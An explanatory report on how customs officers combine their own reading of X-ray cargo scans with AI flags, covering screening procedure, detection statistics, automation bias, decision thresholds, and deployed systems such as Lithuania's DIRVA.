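# How officers rely on AI flags in X-ray cargo screening

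## How cargo is scanned and who decides what happens to it

X-ray cargo screening uses penetrating radiation to examine shipping containers, trucks and rail wagons, so that customs officers can look for smuggled or misdeclared goods without unloading the cargo. Customs administrations call it non-intrusive inspection. The World Customs Organization (WCO), their intergovernmental body, uses that term for any imaging or detection technology that allows cargo to be inspected without opening the means of transport (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026, *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution*). An officer reads the image and either releases the cargo or detains it for further examination. Several administrations, including those of India, China and the Netherlands, have developed software that analyses the same image and flags what looks suspicious. Officers who work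 alongside such software can see whether it has flagged the image when they decide what to do with the cargo.

The volume of scans explains much of the interest in this software. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) put more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles through its large scanners in fiscal year 2025, according to *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* (Sabatino, 2026), testimony to Congress by the acting head of its field operations. The share of commercial vehicles that CBP scans at land borders rose from 16 to 27 percent between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, according to *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), testimony at the same hearing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Someone has to read every extra scan, and officials at all four field offices with the newest scanners told GAO that they did not always have the staff to use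 them fully. Sabatino lists artificial intelligence "to reduce manual image analysis" among the plans for more than a billion dollars of new funding.

### One container, from declaration to result

A hypothetical container can illustrate the American procedure, which official descriptions from 2025 and 2026 cover in the most detail. The forty-foot container crosses a land border on a truck. Its papers declare flat-pack wardrobes, but someone has hidden cigarettes behind the first rows of cartons to avoid paying duty.

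Screening begins with cargo information sent electronically before the shipment arrives. Harmonising this information is the first core element of the WCO's *Framework of Standards*. CBP combines it with police intelligence and a computerised risk-targeting system to identify high-risk shipments before they reach the border. Many administrations also scan a small random sample to try to catch smugglers who have learned to make a shipment look harmless, according to *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security*, a review of the early research by Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues (2016).

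Trucks used to be selected for scanning based on risk. At American land borders, the large scanners were mostly in the secondary inspection area, where officers send vehicles that already look suspicious. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) reports that since 2020 CBP has been installing drive-through portals ahead of the first inspection booth. These scan every vehicle in the lane unless the driver takes an opt-out lane. Officers who read portal images therefore see mostly ordinary freight, instead of the already suspect loads sent to secondary inspection. Rail scanners also image every container on the train.

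The portal sends its image of the wardrobes to a command centre, sometimes a remote one. An officer there, who may never see the truck, checks the image for signs of contraband or a hidden person and reports the result to the officer in the booth. If the image reader wants further inspection, the booth officer refers the truck to secondary. If the reader saw nothing, the booth officer still interviews the driver and checks the documents, and may refer the truck anyway.

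If the officer reading the scan notices something odd in the middle of the load, officers in secondary inspection first try to locate it with dogs, handheld X-ray devices, videoscopes for spaces nobody can reach, or density meters that register a change behind a panel. They may then unload the cargo, take parts of the vehicle apart or drill into it. Rogers and colleagues call physical inspection very slow and expensive, because officers have to document it well enough for use as evidence and work carefully enough to avoid paying compensation if the cargo turns out to be harmless. CBP's own figures, reported in Opportimes' *Reviews at U.S. Customs* (2025), put a scan at about 8 minutes and a physical examination at up to 120. But *X-Ray Exam*, by the freight forwarder Flexport, tells customers to expect the X-ray examination of a sea container alone to take one to three days, since the container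 has to wait its turn at the terminal.

Somebody then records the result. If officers detained the container, they know whether it held cigarettes or wardrobes, but if they released it, they usually never find out. American authorities can demand goods back for up to 180 days after release, according to Cole International's *Survival guide for shipping container inspections*, but they need a reason to do so, and a smuggler will have emptied the container by then. By CBP's count, the truck portals played a part in 34 seizures between May 2024 and May 2025, which included more than 9,400 kilograms of drugs. Those totals don't show how many trucks carrying contraband passed through the same portals with a clean reading.

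The record also matters for the software, because developers train it on past images with known contents. Dutch Customs reported in WCO News' *Automated detection* (2022) that it did not produce enough images of cargo containing a threat and had turned to Australian, Belgian and Brazilian colleagues for more. In its workshop slides, *Automated X-ray image interpretation* (2023), it asked for a development environment that links the image to the declaration and the inspection result.

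Formally, a person decides what happens to the cargo. Bracceschi (2021) says this of scanning in general in *The challenges of X-ray image analysis and the value of training*, though her employer sells training for human readers and so has an interest in the claim. An American bill of February 2025 would let civilian image technicians recommend release or referral, while supervisory officers would keep the final authority, according to congress.wiki's summary, *BEST Facilitation Act* (2025). The Dutch slides allow for more automation, calling for one user interface with options for human, partly automated and fully automated interpretation.

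### What the X-ray shows

In a transmission scan the source stands on one side of the cargo and the detector on the other. Each point of the image records how much radiation got through. Ignoring scatter and the mix of energies in a real beam, the rule is

I = I₀ · exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …)),

where I₀ is the radiation that enters, I is what reaches the detector, x is the thickness of each layer in the way and μ is how strongly its material absorbs. The layers multiply. If the wardrobes let through half the radiation and the cigarettes four-fifths of the rest, the detector receives two-fifths. A somewhat thicker stack of chipboard would leave the same two-fifths and the same shade of grey. What can give the cigarettes away is an edge, or a fine repeating texture that chipboard does not have. (The multiplication also makes threat image projection possible: a computer can insert contraband into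 a real scan by multiplying two images.)

Dense goods can block X-rays. According to CBP figures that GAO reproduces, a low-energy X-ray system penetrates 4 inches of steel and a high-energy system penetrates 11 to 13 inches. Where no X-rays get through, the image is dark, and Bracceschi reports that the usual advice is to scan again from another angle or search by hand. Drugs and explosives can also appear faint in transmission images. Backscatter systems, which record the radiation that bounces back towards the source, show these light organic materials better but cannot penetrate thick or dense ones, so many scanners produce both kinds of image.

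The X-ray beam spreads out like a fan, which also distorts the image. Objects near the source look larger and higher up than they are. An officer who does not allow for this may be unable to tell the search team whether a package lies on the container floor or in a hidden compartment beneath it.

### What the software does

Cargo software performs three kinds of task, and each leaves the officer with different work.

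The simplest method to describe is recognition, in which a program learns what a given item looks like in a scan and marks the places that resemble it. ACXIS, an EU-funded project that ran from 2013 to 2017 with Dutch and Swiss customs, used texture to recognise cigarettes and shape to recognise weapons, according to its poster, *Automated Comparison of X-ray Images for cargo Scanning*. In one early result cited by Rogers and colleagues, a neural network found 90 percent of small metallic threats while marking 0.8 percent of harmless images. The test used real software, but the developers had inserted the threats into scans by computer, and no officer took part. A recognition flag shows the officer what to look for, such as cigarettes.

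An anomaly detector learns from harmless images what normal cargo looks like and marks departures from it. *Evaluation of a Dual Convolutional Neural Network Architecture for Object-wise Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes this approach for baggage. The detector needs no examples of contraband, which helps when smugglers keep changing their methods. Dutch Customs has trained one on refrigerated containers to find anomalies associated with drugs. But most unusual things are innocent. Rogers and colleagues remarked that with an early method, which compared a new scan with an old scan of the same vehicle, an anomalous region would very rarely be an actual threat and false alarms would probably be extremely frequent. An officer who receives this kind of flag still has to work out what the object is.

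The third task is to compare the image with the declaration. Programs already did this well at the time of the 2016 review for containers declared empty, which made up about a fifth of all cargo in it. One program caught 99.3 percent of the containers that were not empty and raised a false alarm on 0.7 percent of those that were. Full containers were much harder, because the program has to match the image to one of the codes of the Harmonized System, the international numbering of traded goods. An early attempt managed 48 percent accuracy with 5 percent false alarms. Che (2018), in *A Comprehensive Solution for Deep-Learning Based Cargo Inspection to Discriminate Goods*, tried to improve on image matching by using manifest data to filter out implausible codes and leaving a person to judge the rest. These figures are too old to be a good guide to current products, but it is still a difficulty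 that goods under a single code can look very different from one another. Chinese customs found this when it deployed such programs, which it describes in *Automating image analysis* in WCO News.

In the Chinese design, programs for prohibited items such as firearms run on every image, but the recognition programs run only if they fit the declaration. No cigarette detector would therefore examine the container of wardrobes unless cigarettes are on the prohibited list. To find the cigarettes, the software would have to detect that part of the load does not look like furniture.

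Whatever the task, the AI's output can take two forms. The Dutch pill detector of 2022, for example, could draw a rectangle on the analyst's screen or send a probability score to the system that ranks risk. In this report, the rectangle counts as a flag, and so does a score that passes a set threshold.

### Four outcomes and who pays for them

The officer detains or releases, and the load contains illicit goods or does not. That makes four outcomes.

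| | Officer detains | Officer releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Illicit goods in the load** | Hit. The search has a purpose, and the smuggler bears the loss. | Miss. The public bears the harm or the lost duty, and usually nobody at the port finds out. |
| **No illicit goods in the load** | False alarm. The trader bears the delay and may bear fees; customs spends officers' time and may owe compensation. | Correct release. The only cost is the scan and the minutes of reading. |

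An officer finds out about a false alarm within hours, while the driver and importer are waiting for their goods. A miss may do far more harm, if drugs are sold or weapons delivered, but that harm happens somewhere else and the officer rarely hears about it. An officer who learned only from daily work would therefore learn mainly to avoid false alarms.

Counting the same outcomes over many images gives the standard measures. *Assisted Target Recognition for X-ray Cargo Scanning* (Sterchi and Visser, 2017), the validation study of the ACXIS project, is the closest to a direct test with customs staff. The participants were 46 employees of Dutch customs and 21 of Swiss customs. The flags were simulated, with markings placed by experts by hand, because the real programs were unfinished. Each part of the test had 96 cargo images.

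Illicit goods were present in 24 of the 96 images, a *prevalence* of 25 percent. The simulated software flagged 18 of those 24, a *hit rate* of 75 percent. It also flagged 18 of the 72 harmless images, a *false alarm rate* of 25 percent. Half of the 36 flags were right, a *precision* of 50 percent. Hit rate and false alarm rate can also describe the officer alone, or the officer and software together. Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the software, and the prevalence here was set for a laboratory test so that it would yield enough cases to analyse. To measure prevalence in live traffic, an administration would have to search a random sample of loads thoroughly, which can take up to two hours per load.

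### What an officer can do with a flag

Four more words describe the officer's side, and everyday speech runs them together.

*Trust* is an attitude. An officer who believes the cigarette detector will help her, perhaps because it caught two loads last month, trusts it even if she still reads every image in full. *Reliance* is behaviour. She relies on the detector when she lets its output shape her decision, for example by glancing at the middle of a load of wardrobes she would otherwise have studied, because the software didn't flag it. Some researchers use the word only for this case, acting on the absence of a flag. *Compliance* is responding to a flag as if it were right, as when the software draws a box over the cartons and she detains the truck.

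None of this is a mistake in itself. *Automation bias* occurs when the software's output replaces the officer's own search and weighing of the evidence, so that she repeats its errors. Suppose two officers detain the wardrobes after the same flag. One has looked at the marked area, seen a texture that does not belong to chipboard and checked it against the declaration. The other has seen the box and pressed the button. The log has the same entry for both, and their decisions may differ only when the software is wrong. A high rate of agreement with the software is therefore not enough alone to tell whether officers are judging the evidence or merely confirming the flag.

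### Why cargo is not baggage

Most experiments on how people use flags in X-ray images come from airports, where screening differs from customs work in ways that affect the results.

The most obvious difference between cargo and baggage is size. Rogers and colleagues give the volume of a forty-foot container as 67.6 cubic metres, roughly a thousand times the 0.063 cubic metres of a cabin bag. Containers also have steel walls instead of fabric or plastic. A handgun that fills much of a baggage image is tiny in a cargo image and surrounded by far more clutter. The high X-ray energies needed to penetrate a container also make it harder to tell materials apart, so the colour coding used in airport scanners is less useful for cargo. However, some cargo, such as tyres and machinery, shows more texture than most luggage, and programs can exploit this.

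Customs officers and airport screeners also look for different kinds of goods. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues studied professional airport screeners using software that highlights areas that might contain explosives. A bomb is forbidden in a cabin bag whatever papers the passenger carries. Some goods that customs officers look for, such as cocaine, are also forbidden regardless of paperwork, but Sterchi and Visser point out that many others need permits and are illicit only if the waybill does not properly declare them. A program could correctly identify cigarettes and still raise a false alarm because the importer had declared them. The officer has to read the image and the paperwork together, which screeners in airport experiments seldom have to do.

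Doubts about a scan are harder to resolve for cargo than for airport baggage. An airport screener can have a bag opened a few metres away, whereas a customs officer who orders a search may be committing colleagues to two hours of unloading.

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that these differences limit how well skill carries over from one kind of image to another. Galea (2009), in *Human factors in cargo X-ray examination systems*, a master's thesis at Deakin University in Australia, compared target detection in baggage and postal images. Performance differed significantly on several measures, which Galea took as evidence that the two "may constitute separate expertise domains". Post is not container freight, but a parcel resembles a suitcase much more than a container does, so if expertise divides even there, it may not carry over to containers. The ACXIS study gives a more direct hint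 that skill does not fully transfer between customs services. Its test images all came from Dutch customs, and the Swiss participants, who were used to images that looked notably different, raised more false alarms.

Some findings hold for both cargo and baggage screening. Rogers and colleagues report that people reading cargo images did no better with artificial colouring than with greyscale, and that a baggage study had a similar result. Computer-based training also improved detection in both settings.

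Airport experiments can show what kinds of mistake people make with flags and when those mistakes become more common. For example, a person who has seen many false alarms may start to discount the next one, whether the image shows a suitcase or a truck. But hit rates, reading times and the number of false alarms officers will tolerate all depend on the image, the goods and the cost of a search, so airport figures for these should not be used as estimates for customs. Customs searches are more expensive, which might make officers more sceptical of flags than airport screeners are, or only slower to act on them. An experiment in which opening a bag costs almost nothing cannot show which of these happens.

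## What a flag, or its absence, should change

Probability theory provides a standard for judging whether an officer is too sceptical of a flag or not sceptical enough. An administration that knows how often its software is right, and how rare illicit goods are, can work out how far a flag should raise an officer's suspicion and how far the absence of a flag should lower it. Officers rely on the software too much if its output changes their suspicion by more than this, and too little if it changes it by less. If the administration can also quantify the harm from a needless search and from a missed load, it can work out how much suspicion justifies detaining the cargo.

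### What a flag is worth when contraband is rare

The simulated software in the ACXIS test had a hit rate of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 25 percent. Bayes' rule gives its precision at any prevalence:

precision = H·π / (H·π + F·(1 − π)),

where H is the hit rate, F the false alarm rate and π the prevalence. At the test's prevalence of 1 in 4, the two terms in the denominator are both 0.1875, which gives the precision of 50 percent.

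At a border crossing where 1 truck in 1,000 carries contraband, 100 of every 100,000 trucks would be illicit, and the same software would flag 75 of them. It would also flag 24,975 of the 99,900 harmless trucks, so only 75 of its 25,050 flags, or about 0.3 percent, would be correct. Of the 74,950 trucks without a flag, 25 would carry contraband, or about 0.033 percent.

The effect of a flag is easier to follow in odds. Before the scan, the odds that a given truck is illicit are 1 to 999. A flag appears on 75 percent of illicit images and 25 percent of harmless ones, so it is three times as common on illicit images. This ratio of 3 is the flag's *likelihood ratio*, and the odds after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by 3. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 25/75, so it cuts the odds to a third.

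These two multipliers stay the same at any prevalence, as long as the hit and false alarm rates do. An officer who concluded from the laboratory test that half of all flags are right would greatly overestimate how often they are right at the crossing. Learning that a flag triples the odds of contraband would serve the officer in both places. Even when 99.7 percent of flags are wrong, a flag is still informative, because a flagged truck is nine times as likely to carry contraband as an unflagged one.

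### What published find rates suggest about prevalence

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and published results allow only a rough check on it. GAO counted more than 8,400 incidents in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, about 1,700 a year, in which large scanners at American land crossings helped to find contraband or hidden people. Dividing that annual figure by the 17 million scans CBP made in fiscal year 2025 gives roughly one find per 10,000 scans. The comparison is loose because the scans include seaports and are from a later year.

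Sabatino says 110,000 pounds of narcotics were found in those 17 million scans, but not how many loads that was. Seizures at the new drive-through portals averaged about 23 kilograms of drugs in passenger lanes and 276 in truck lanes. If the loads were of similar weight, a rough guess would be between 180 and 2,200 loads, or one for every 8,000 to 94,000 scans.

Dutch figures suggest that finds are rarer still, though they cover only cocaine. Customs seized more than 140 consignments of the drug in Dutch ports in 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Cocaine seizures by Customs see sharp rise in 2023* (2024). About 7.5 million containers a year pass through Rotterdam alone, according to an older count in the news site NL Times. On those numbers, customs finds cocaine in fewer than one container in 50,000.

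A find rate is only a lower limit on prevalence, because it leaves out the illicit loads that got through. An administration would make one find in 10,000 scans if 1 load in 1,000 were illicit and it caught a tenth of them, or if 1 in 10,000 were illicit and it caught them all. At the lower prevalence, about 0.03 percent of the ACXIS software's flags would be right.

Prevalence also depends on where the scanner is. GAO, citing CBP's scanning plan, reports that over 90 percent of drug seizures in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 came from the roughly 2 percent of passenger vehicles scanned in secondary inspection. The find rate among those vehicles was therefore about 45 times the average for all passenger vehicles. This is partly because officers examined the other vehicles less closely, but most drivers in secondary were there because someone already suspected them. A flag on the same image should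 therefore worry an officer more in secondary than at a drive-through portal.

The closest figures to a published precision are for human judgement. In fiscal year 2024, scans ahead of the first booth led to more than 15,000 referrals of commercial vehicles to secondary inspection and almost 28,000 of passenger vehicles. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the portals there contributed to 34 seizures from commercial vehicles and 48 from passenger vehicles. If the two periods were alike, about 1 in 440 truck referrals and 1 in 580 car referrals ended in a seizure, or around 0.2 percent of each. A referral with no seizure does not prove that the vehicle was clean, and the inspection may take only a few minutes with a dog. Still, the figures suggest that a precision well below 1 percent is ordinary in this work, and that an officer should not take it as evidence that the software, or the colleague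 at the screen, is useless.

### When suspicion justifies detention

How likely must contraband be before an officer detains the truck? Let D be the cost of a needless detention, R the cost of releasing illicit cargo, and p the probability that this load is illicit, given everything the officer knows. Releasing it costs p·R on average. Detaining it costs (1 − p)·D on average, since the detention is needless only if the load is harmless. Detention is the cheaper choice when p·R is greater than (1 − p)·D, which rearranges to

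detain if p > D / (D + R).

The derivation assumes that a search finds whatever is there. If searches often miss it, R is smaller, because it counts only the harm that a search would prevent.

D should include costs to everyone. Dutch customs does not charge for scanning or searching a container, according to *Costs with x-ray scan and inspection in the port of Rotterdam*, a page from the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst). But the declarant pays other companies to transport the container to and from the scanner, measure hazardous gases, and load and unload. An administration that counted only its own officers' hours would set D too low and detain too many containers.

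Suppose, for illustration, that D is $500 and R is $250,000. The threshold is then 500/250,500, or about 0.2 percent. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a flag alone raises the probability to 0.3 percent, which is above the threshold, so an officer who knew nothing else should detain every flagged truck. But the officer has also looked at the image, which gives her more information than the flag alone.

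Suppose an officer screens two containers. The software flags the first, but she studies the marked area and the rest of the load and sees nothing wrong. If she sees nothing wrong in 20 percent of illicit loads and 80 percent of harmless ones, this finding has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The software does not flag the second container, but she notices a texture behind the front cartons that appears in 5 percent of illicit loads and 0.5 percent of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 10.

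| | Flag, then a clear reading | No flag, but an odd texture |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the scan | 1 to 999 | 1 to 999 |
| Multiply for the software | × 3 | × 1/3 |
| Multiply for the officer's reading | × 1/4 | × 10 |
| Probability of illicit goods | 0.075% | 0.33% |
| Average cost of releasing | $188 | $831 |
| Average cost of detaining | $500 | $498 |
| Cheaper decision | Release | Detain |

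In both cases the officer should override the software, and in both cases she has still used its output. Had the second container carried a flag, the odds would have been nine times higher. (Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the officer and the software make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for cargo.)

Either decision may turn out badly. Of 10,000 flagged containers that officers release after readings like the first, seven or eight will contain contraband. If someone later finds the contraband in one of them, the officer will seem to have ignored a warning, but detaining all 10,000 would have cost more than it saved.

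### Why the cost of a miss is hard to price

These results are sensitive to R, which nobody really knows. Sabatino describes a truck of decorative items that officers stopped at Laredo in November 2025 with nearly 2,000 pounds of methamphetamine, which had a street value of $16 million. With R at $16 million and D still at $500, the threshold drops to about 0.003 percent. Even the unflagged trucks, at 0.033 percent, would be about ten times the threshold, and the officer should detain every truck. For a few boxes of cigarettes with $5,000 in unpaid duty, the threshold rises to 9 percent. The officer would then need to see something 33 times as common in illicit loads as in harmless ones before detaining even a flagged truck.

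Street value is a poor measure of harm. It is what buyers would have paid, which reflects little of the illness and violence that follow from the sale. A seizure also doesn't prevent all of that harm if the smugglers send a replacement the next week. Unpaid duty is much easier to calculate than harm, so an administration risks weighing cigarettes precisely and firearms only vaguely.

Smugglers can also change R. The Loadstar, a logistics news site, reported a Dutch chief prosecutor's remark that large single hauls of drugs had given way to smaller amounts in more containers. If the same quantity travels in five times as many containers, R per container falls to a fifth while prevalence rises fivefold. The two changes nearly cancel out in the detention rule, but smaller packages are harder for both officers and software to detect.

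A single threshold for all goods therefore makes little sense. A flag from a weapons detector and one from a cigarette detector may warrant different decisions even if both detectors have the same precision.

### When there are too few searches to go round

The cost rule assumes that a search team is available for every container. At the hypothetical crossing above, detaining trucks on a flag alone would mean 25,050 searches per 100,000 trucks. At two hours each, CBP's upper figure for a physical examination, those searches would take about 50,000 hours of work.

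Ports search a small part of what they scan. In the mid-2000s, Australian customs aimed to inspect 133,000 twenty-foot container units a year and physically examine 13,300, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Container Examination Facilities Follow-up*. Software with the ACXIS rates would have flagged about 33,000 units, two and a half times as many as officers could open. NL Times reported that Rotterdam scanned about 40,000 containers a year and opened 6,500. The software would have produced at least 10,000 flags there.

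When search slots are limited, officers should rank loads by how much a search is expected to save, p·R − (1 − p)·D, and work down the list until the slots run out. This effectively raises the threshold for a search, because searching one container now means giving up whatever the team would have found in the next. An officer can therefore be right to detain a container on a quiet night and to release an identical one on a busy morning, even though an auditor who saw only the two images would call the decisions inconsistent.

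This problem is closely related to the Neyman–Pearson criterion in statistics, which is to catch as much as possible under a fixed limit on false alarms. When contraband is rare, a limit on searches is almost the same as a limit on false alarms. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* reports that setting a cut-off on the likelihood ratio is the best possible method for meeting this criterion and for minimising average loss. It also cautions that these classical criteria treat the decision-maker as a kind of physical sensor, whereas fatigue, mental load and attitudes to risk influence people.

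### Separating skill from caution

An officer who catches more contraband after her port installs new software may have become better at telling illicit loads from harmless ones, or she may just be detaining more of everything. Psychologists use a model called signal detection theory to analyse such yes-or-no judgements. Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory* that it lets an experimenter estimate the ability to discriminate separately from the preference for answering yes.

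The model assumes that every image produces some degree of suspicion in the reader. Illicit images produce more on average, but both kinds vary and the two ranges overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the degree of suspicion at which the reader starts to say yes. If both kinds of image vary equally and follow the bell curve, then

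d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into its position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 is guessing. A positive c means a reluctance to detain and a negative c a readiness to do so.

The same formulas apply to software. For a hit rate of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 25 percent, the z-scores are 0.674 and −0.674, so d′ is 1.35 and c is 0. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a 2019 experiment that measured response bias separately, certified screeners scored 2.31 on detection and novices scored 1.32. These screening figures come from airports, so they are at best a loose guide to customs officers.

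Someone has to choose the alarm threshold, the score above which the officer sees a flag. Moving it changes c but not d′. The table shows the effect of changing only the threshold for the software with a d′ of 1.35, at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

| Alarm threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flags per 100,000 loads | Illicit share of flagged loads | Illicit share of unflagged loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
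| Strict | 38% | 5% | 5,033 | 0.76% | 0.065% |
| Middle | 75% | 25% | 25,050 | 0.30% | 0.033% |
| Lenient | 91% | 50% | 50,041 | 0.18% | 0.018% |

A strict threshold makes a flag more informative and its absence less so. Under the lenient threshold, half of all trucks are flagged and a flag barely doubles the odds, but the absence of a flag is about the best evidence of safety this software can give. The better threshold depends on what officers do after a flag. If they send the truck straight to the search team, a false flag wastes a full D and the threshold should be strict. If a flag only prompts an officer to look longer, a false one wastes minutes, and the administration can tolerate many more of them. Officers also need to know when the threshold changes, because what they have learned about flags at one setting is wrong at another.

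### The best an officer and software can do together

The officer also has a criterion, and she should adjust it according to whether the software flagged the image. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology article, gives the formula for the case where misses and false alarms are equally serious. The best cut-off on the likelihood ratio is β* = (1 − p)/p, which corresponds to c* = log(β*)/d′, where p is the probability that a target is present, given the software's output but before the officer's own reading. If one kind of error is more serious than the other, β* must be multiplied by D/R.

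With the same hypothetical costs and a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, an officer working alone should detain a load when what she sees is at least twice as common in illicit loads as in harmless ones. A flag lowers that threshold to two-thirds as common, and the absence of a flag raises it to six times as common. For an officer with an assumed d′ of 1.5, these thresholds give the following results.

| | Illicit loads detained | Harmless loads detained |
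|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 61% | 11% |
| Officer, when there is a flag | 85% | 32% |
| Officer, when there is no flag | 33% | 2.6% |
| Officer with software, all loads | 72% | 9.9% |

With the software's flags, the officer catches more contraband and inconveniences fewer traders than she would alone, even though the software is slightly less accurate than she is. She gets this benefit by examining every image but treating flagged and unflagged ones differently. If she detained every flagged shipment and released the rest, she would only match the software, catching 75 percent of contraband and detaining 25 percent of harmless shipments.

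A plain flag throws information away, because a score just over the threshold looks the same as one far above it. If the officer could weigh the full score against her own impression, and the two made independent errors, their sensitivities would combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

d′ together = √(1.35² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.0.

At the same costs, this ideal-combination benchmark would catch 75 percent of illicit loads and detain 8.8 percent of harmless ones. If the port can search only 1 truck in 100, however, even this ideal pair catches only about 38 percent of the contraband, and the probability of contraband needed to justify detention rises from 0.2 to 1.4 percent.

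Researchers compare people's actual performance with benchmarks of this kind. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people working with a simulated aid that was 93 percent reliable against seven statistical models of shared decisions. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) found that people performed far below the ideal. But coming close to the ideal doesn't prove that people are using an aid skilfully. In the doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), people came closer to it as the aid got worse, because the ideal way to use a worthless aid is to ignore it.

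### When both make the same mistakes

The figure of 2.0 depends on independent errors. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, showed that the performance of an ideal group depends on the correlation among its members' observations as well as on their number and sensitivities. For two readers whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the benchmark becomes

d′ together = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρ·d₁·d₂) / (1 − ρ²)].

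If the AI's sensitivity is 1.35 and the officer's is 1.5, together they reach 1.65 at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 2.0 at zero correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 they reach 1.5, the same as the officer alone.

In cargo screening, the officer's misses and the software's are likely to be somewhat correlated. Both usually read the same image from the same angle, and neither can see what is behind dense goods that have blocked the X-rays. Both may also have learned from the same past seizures, so a hiding place that customs has never discovered is likely to be new to both. The Dutch government reports that customs found cocaine most often in the cooling systems of containers. Most cocaine may travel that way, or the pattern may partly reflect where officers have learned to look. A program trained on their finds would learn to look there too.

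An officer who overlooks the overlap will count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 1 load in 10,000 is illicit and that the software flags a container because of a dark patch in the middle. The officer also sees the patch, and judges it ten times as common in illicit loads as in harmless ones. If she multiplies by 10 for the patch and by 3 for the flag, she gets a 0.3 percent probability that the load is illicit and detains the container. But if the software was responding only to the patch, its flag gives her no further evidence. The probability is then 0.1 percent, and at the costs assumed earlier she should release the container.

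The same error can make a release look safer than it is. No flag and a clear reading by an officer together appear to cut the odds to a twelfth, but if the software and the officer both miss the same hiding place, the second reading adds little. To measure how much their errors overlap, an administration would need to have officers and software read loads with known contents, each without access to the other's results.

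## Choosing how the software enters the decision

A customs administration that installs image-analysis software has to decide when officers see its output and whether they look at every image. These choices determine which of the software's errors officers can correct and how much reading the software saves them. Reducing that reading is often the reason for buying the software. The 2014 enforcement plan of Dutch Customs, for example, presented automation as a way to "do more per time unit".

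The table lists six arrangements, which an administration can combine.

| Arrangement | What the officer still judges | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The officer reads the image and records a view, then sees the flag | The whole image, then whether the flag is a reason to change her mind | Sticking to her first view and dismissing a correct flag |
| The image and the flag appear together | The whole image and what the flag is worth | Letting the flag, or its absence, replace her own search |
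| The software ranks the queue | Every image she gets to, and how long to spend on it | Hurrying over the bottom of the list, or never reaching it |
| The software marks a location | Whether the marked object is illicit and whether the rest of the load is clean | Ending the search at the edge of the box |
| A flag sends the cargo straight to search | Only the images without a flag | Needless searches that nobody filters out |
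| The software clears unflagged cargo unseen | Only the images with a flag | Releasing whatever the software misses |

The previous section's example, an officer and software at a crossing where 1 truck in 1,000 is illicit, shows how much the results can differ. The figures again assume that their errors are independent and that the officer gives each flag the right weight.

| | Illicit loads detained | Harmless loads detained | Images read per 100,000 trucks |
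|---|---|---|---|
| Officer reads everything, no software | 61% | 11% | 100,000 |
| Officer reads everything and sees the flags | 72% | 9.9% | 100,000 |
| Flagged trucks go straight to search, officer reads the rest | 83% | 27% | 74,950 |
| Unflagged trucks go free unseen, officer reads the rest | 63% | 7.9% | 25,050 |

Automatic referral catches the most contraband. It finds 11 or 12 more illicit loads than an officer who reads every image and sees the flags, but it leads to about 17,000 more needless searches. Automatic clearance catches slightly more contraband than an officer working without software, and the officer has to read only a quarter of the images.

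In theory, an officer who examines the flagged images can do at least as well as automatic referral, apart from the time she spends reading them, because she can send every one to search. The case for automatic referral therefore depends on whether officers in practice use flags badly enough to lose that advantage.

### Systems in use

Lithuanian customs uses a system called DIRVA that both ranks vehicles by risk and marks suspect items on their scans. It built DIRVA with the software company Novian, and Lithuanian Customs' *2025 Annual Report* dates the development to that year. When a truck or rail wagon passes a scanner, DIRVA first checks that the image is usable, identifies the type of vehicle, reads the wagon number and finds the matching declaration, according to *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study. It then looks for anomalies, gives each vehicle a risk score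 as a percentage, draws a box around any item that may be undeclared, and ranks the vehicles. Analysts at customs headquarters decide which ones to search.

Much of the benefit may come from automating clerical work. Analysts used to match wagons to declarations by hand, and a mistake could send the search team to the wrong wagon. Analysts have up to 30 minutes for a train of about 60 wagons, so spending less time on paperwork leaves them more time to examine the images.

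An analyst with 30 minutes for 60 wagons has 30 seconds for each. If the analyst spends two minutes on each of the ten highest-ranked wagons, the other fifty get 12 seconds each. If one of the ten is complicated, some wagons may get no look at all. Wagons at the bottom of the list can then be cleared automatically, even though the ranking was only supposed to set the reading order and nobody decided to clear them that way. The pressure was probably lower than usual in 2025, when several border posts were closed. Customs X-rayed 76,846 rail wagons and 101,728 road vehicles that year, about 490 a day, compared with the WTO's figure of around 1,000 images a day when every post is open.

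Unless customs has calibrated the scores against search results, a score of 80 percent does not mean that four in five such wagons contain undeclared goods. Where contraband is as rare as the American and Dutch find rates suggest, very few wagons could have a calibrated score that high. DIRVA stores the result of each physical inspection, so customs could calibrate the scores at least for the wagons it searches. Ranking wagons by score alone also ignores how much harm a miss would do, so a probable load of cigarettes would come ahead of a possible load of weapons.

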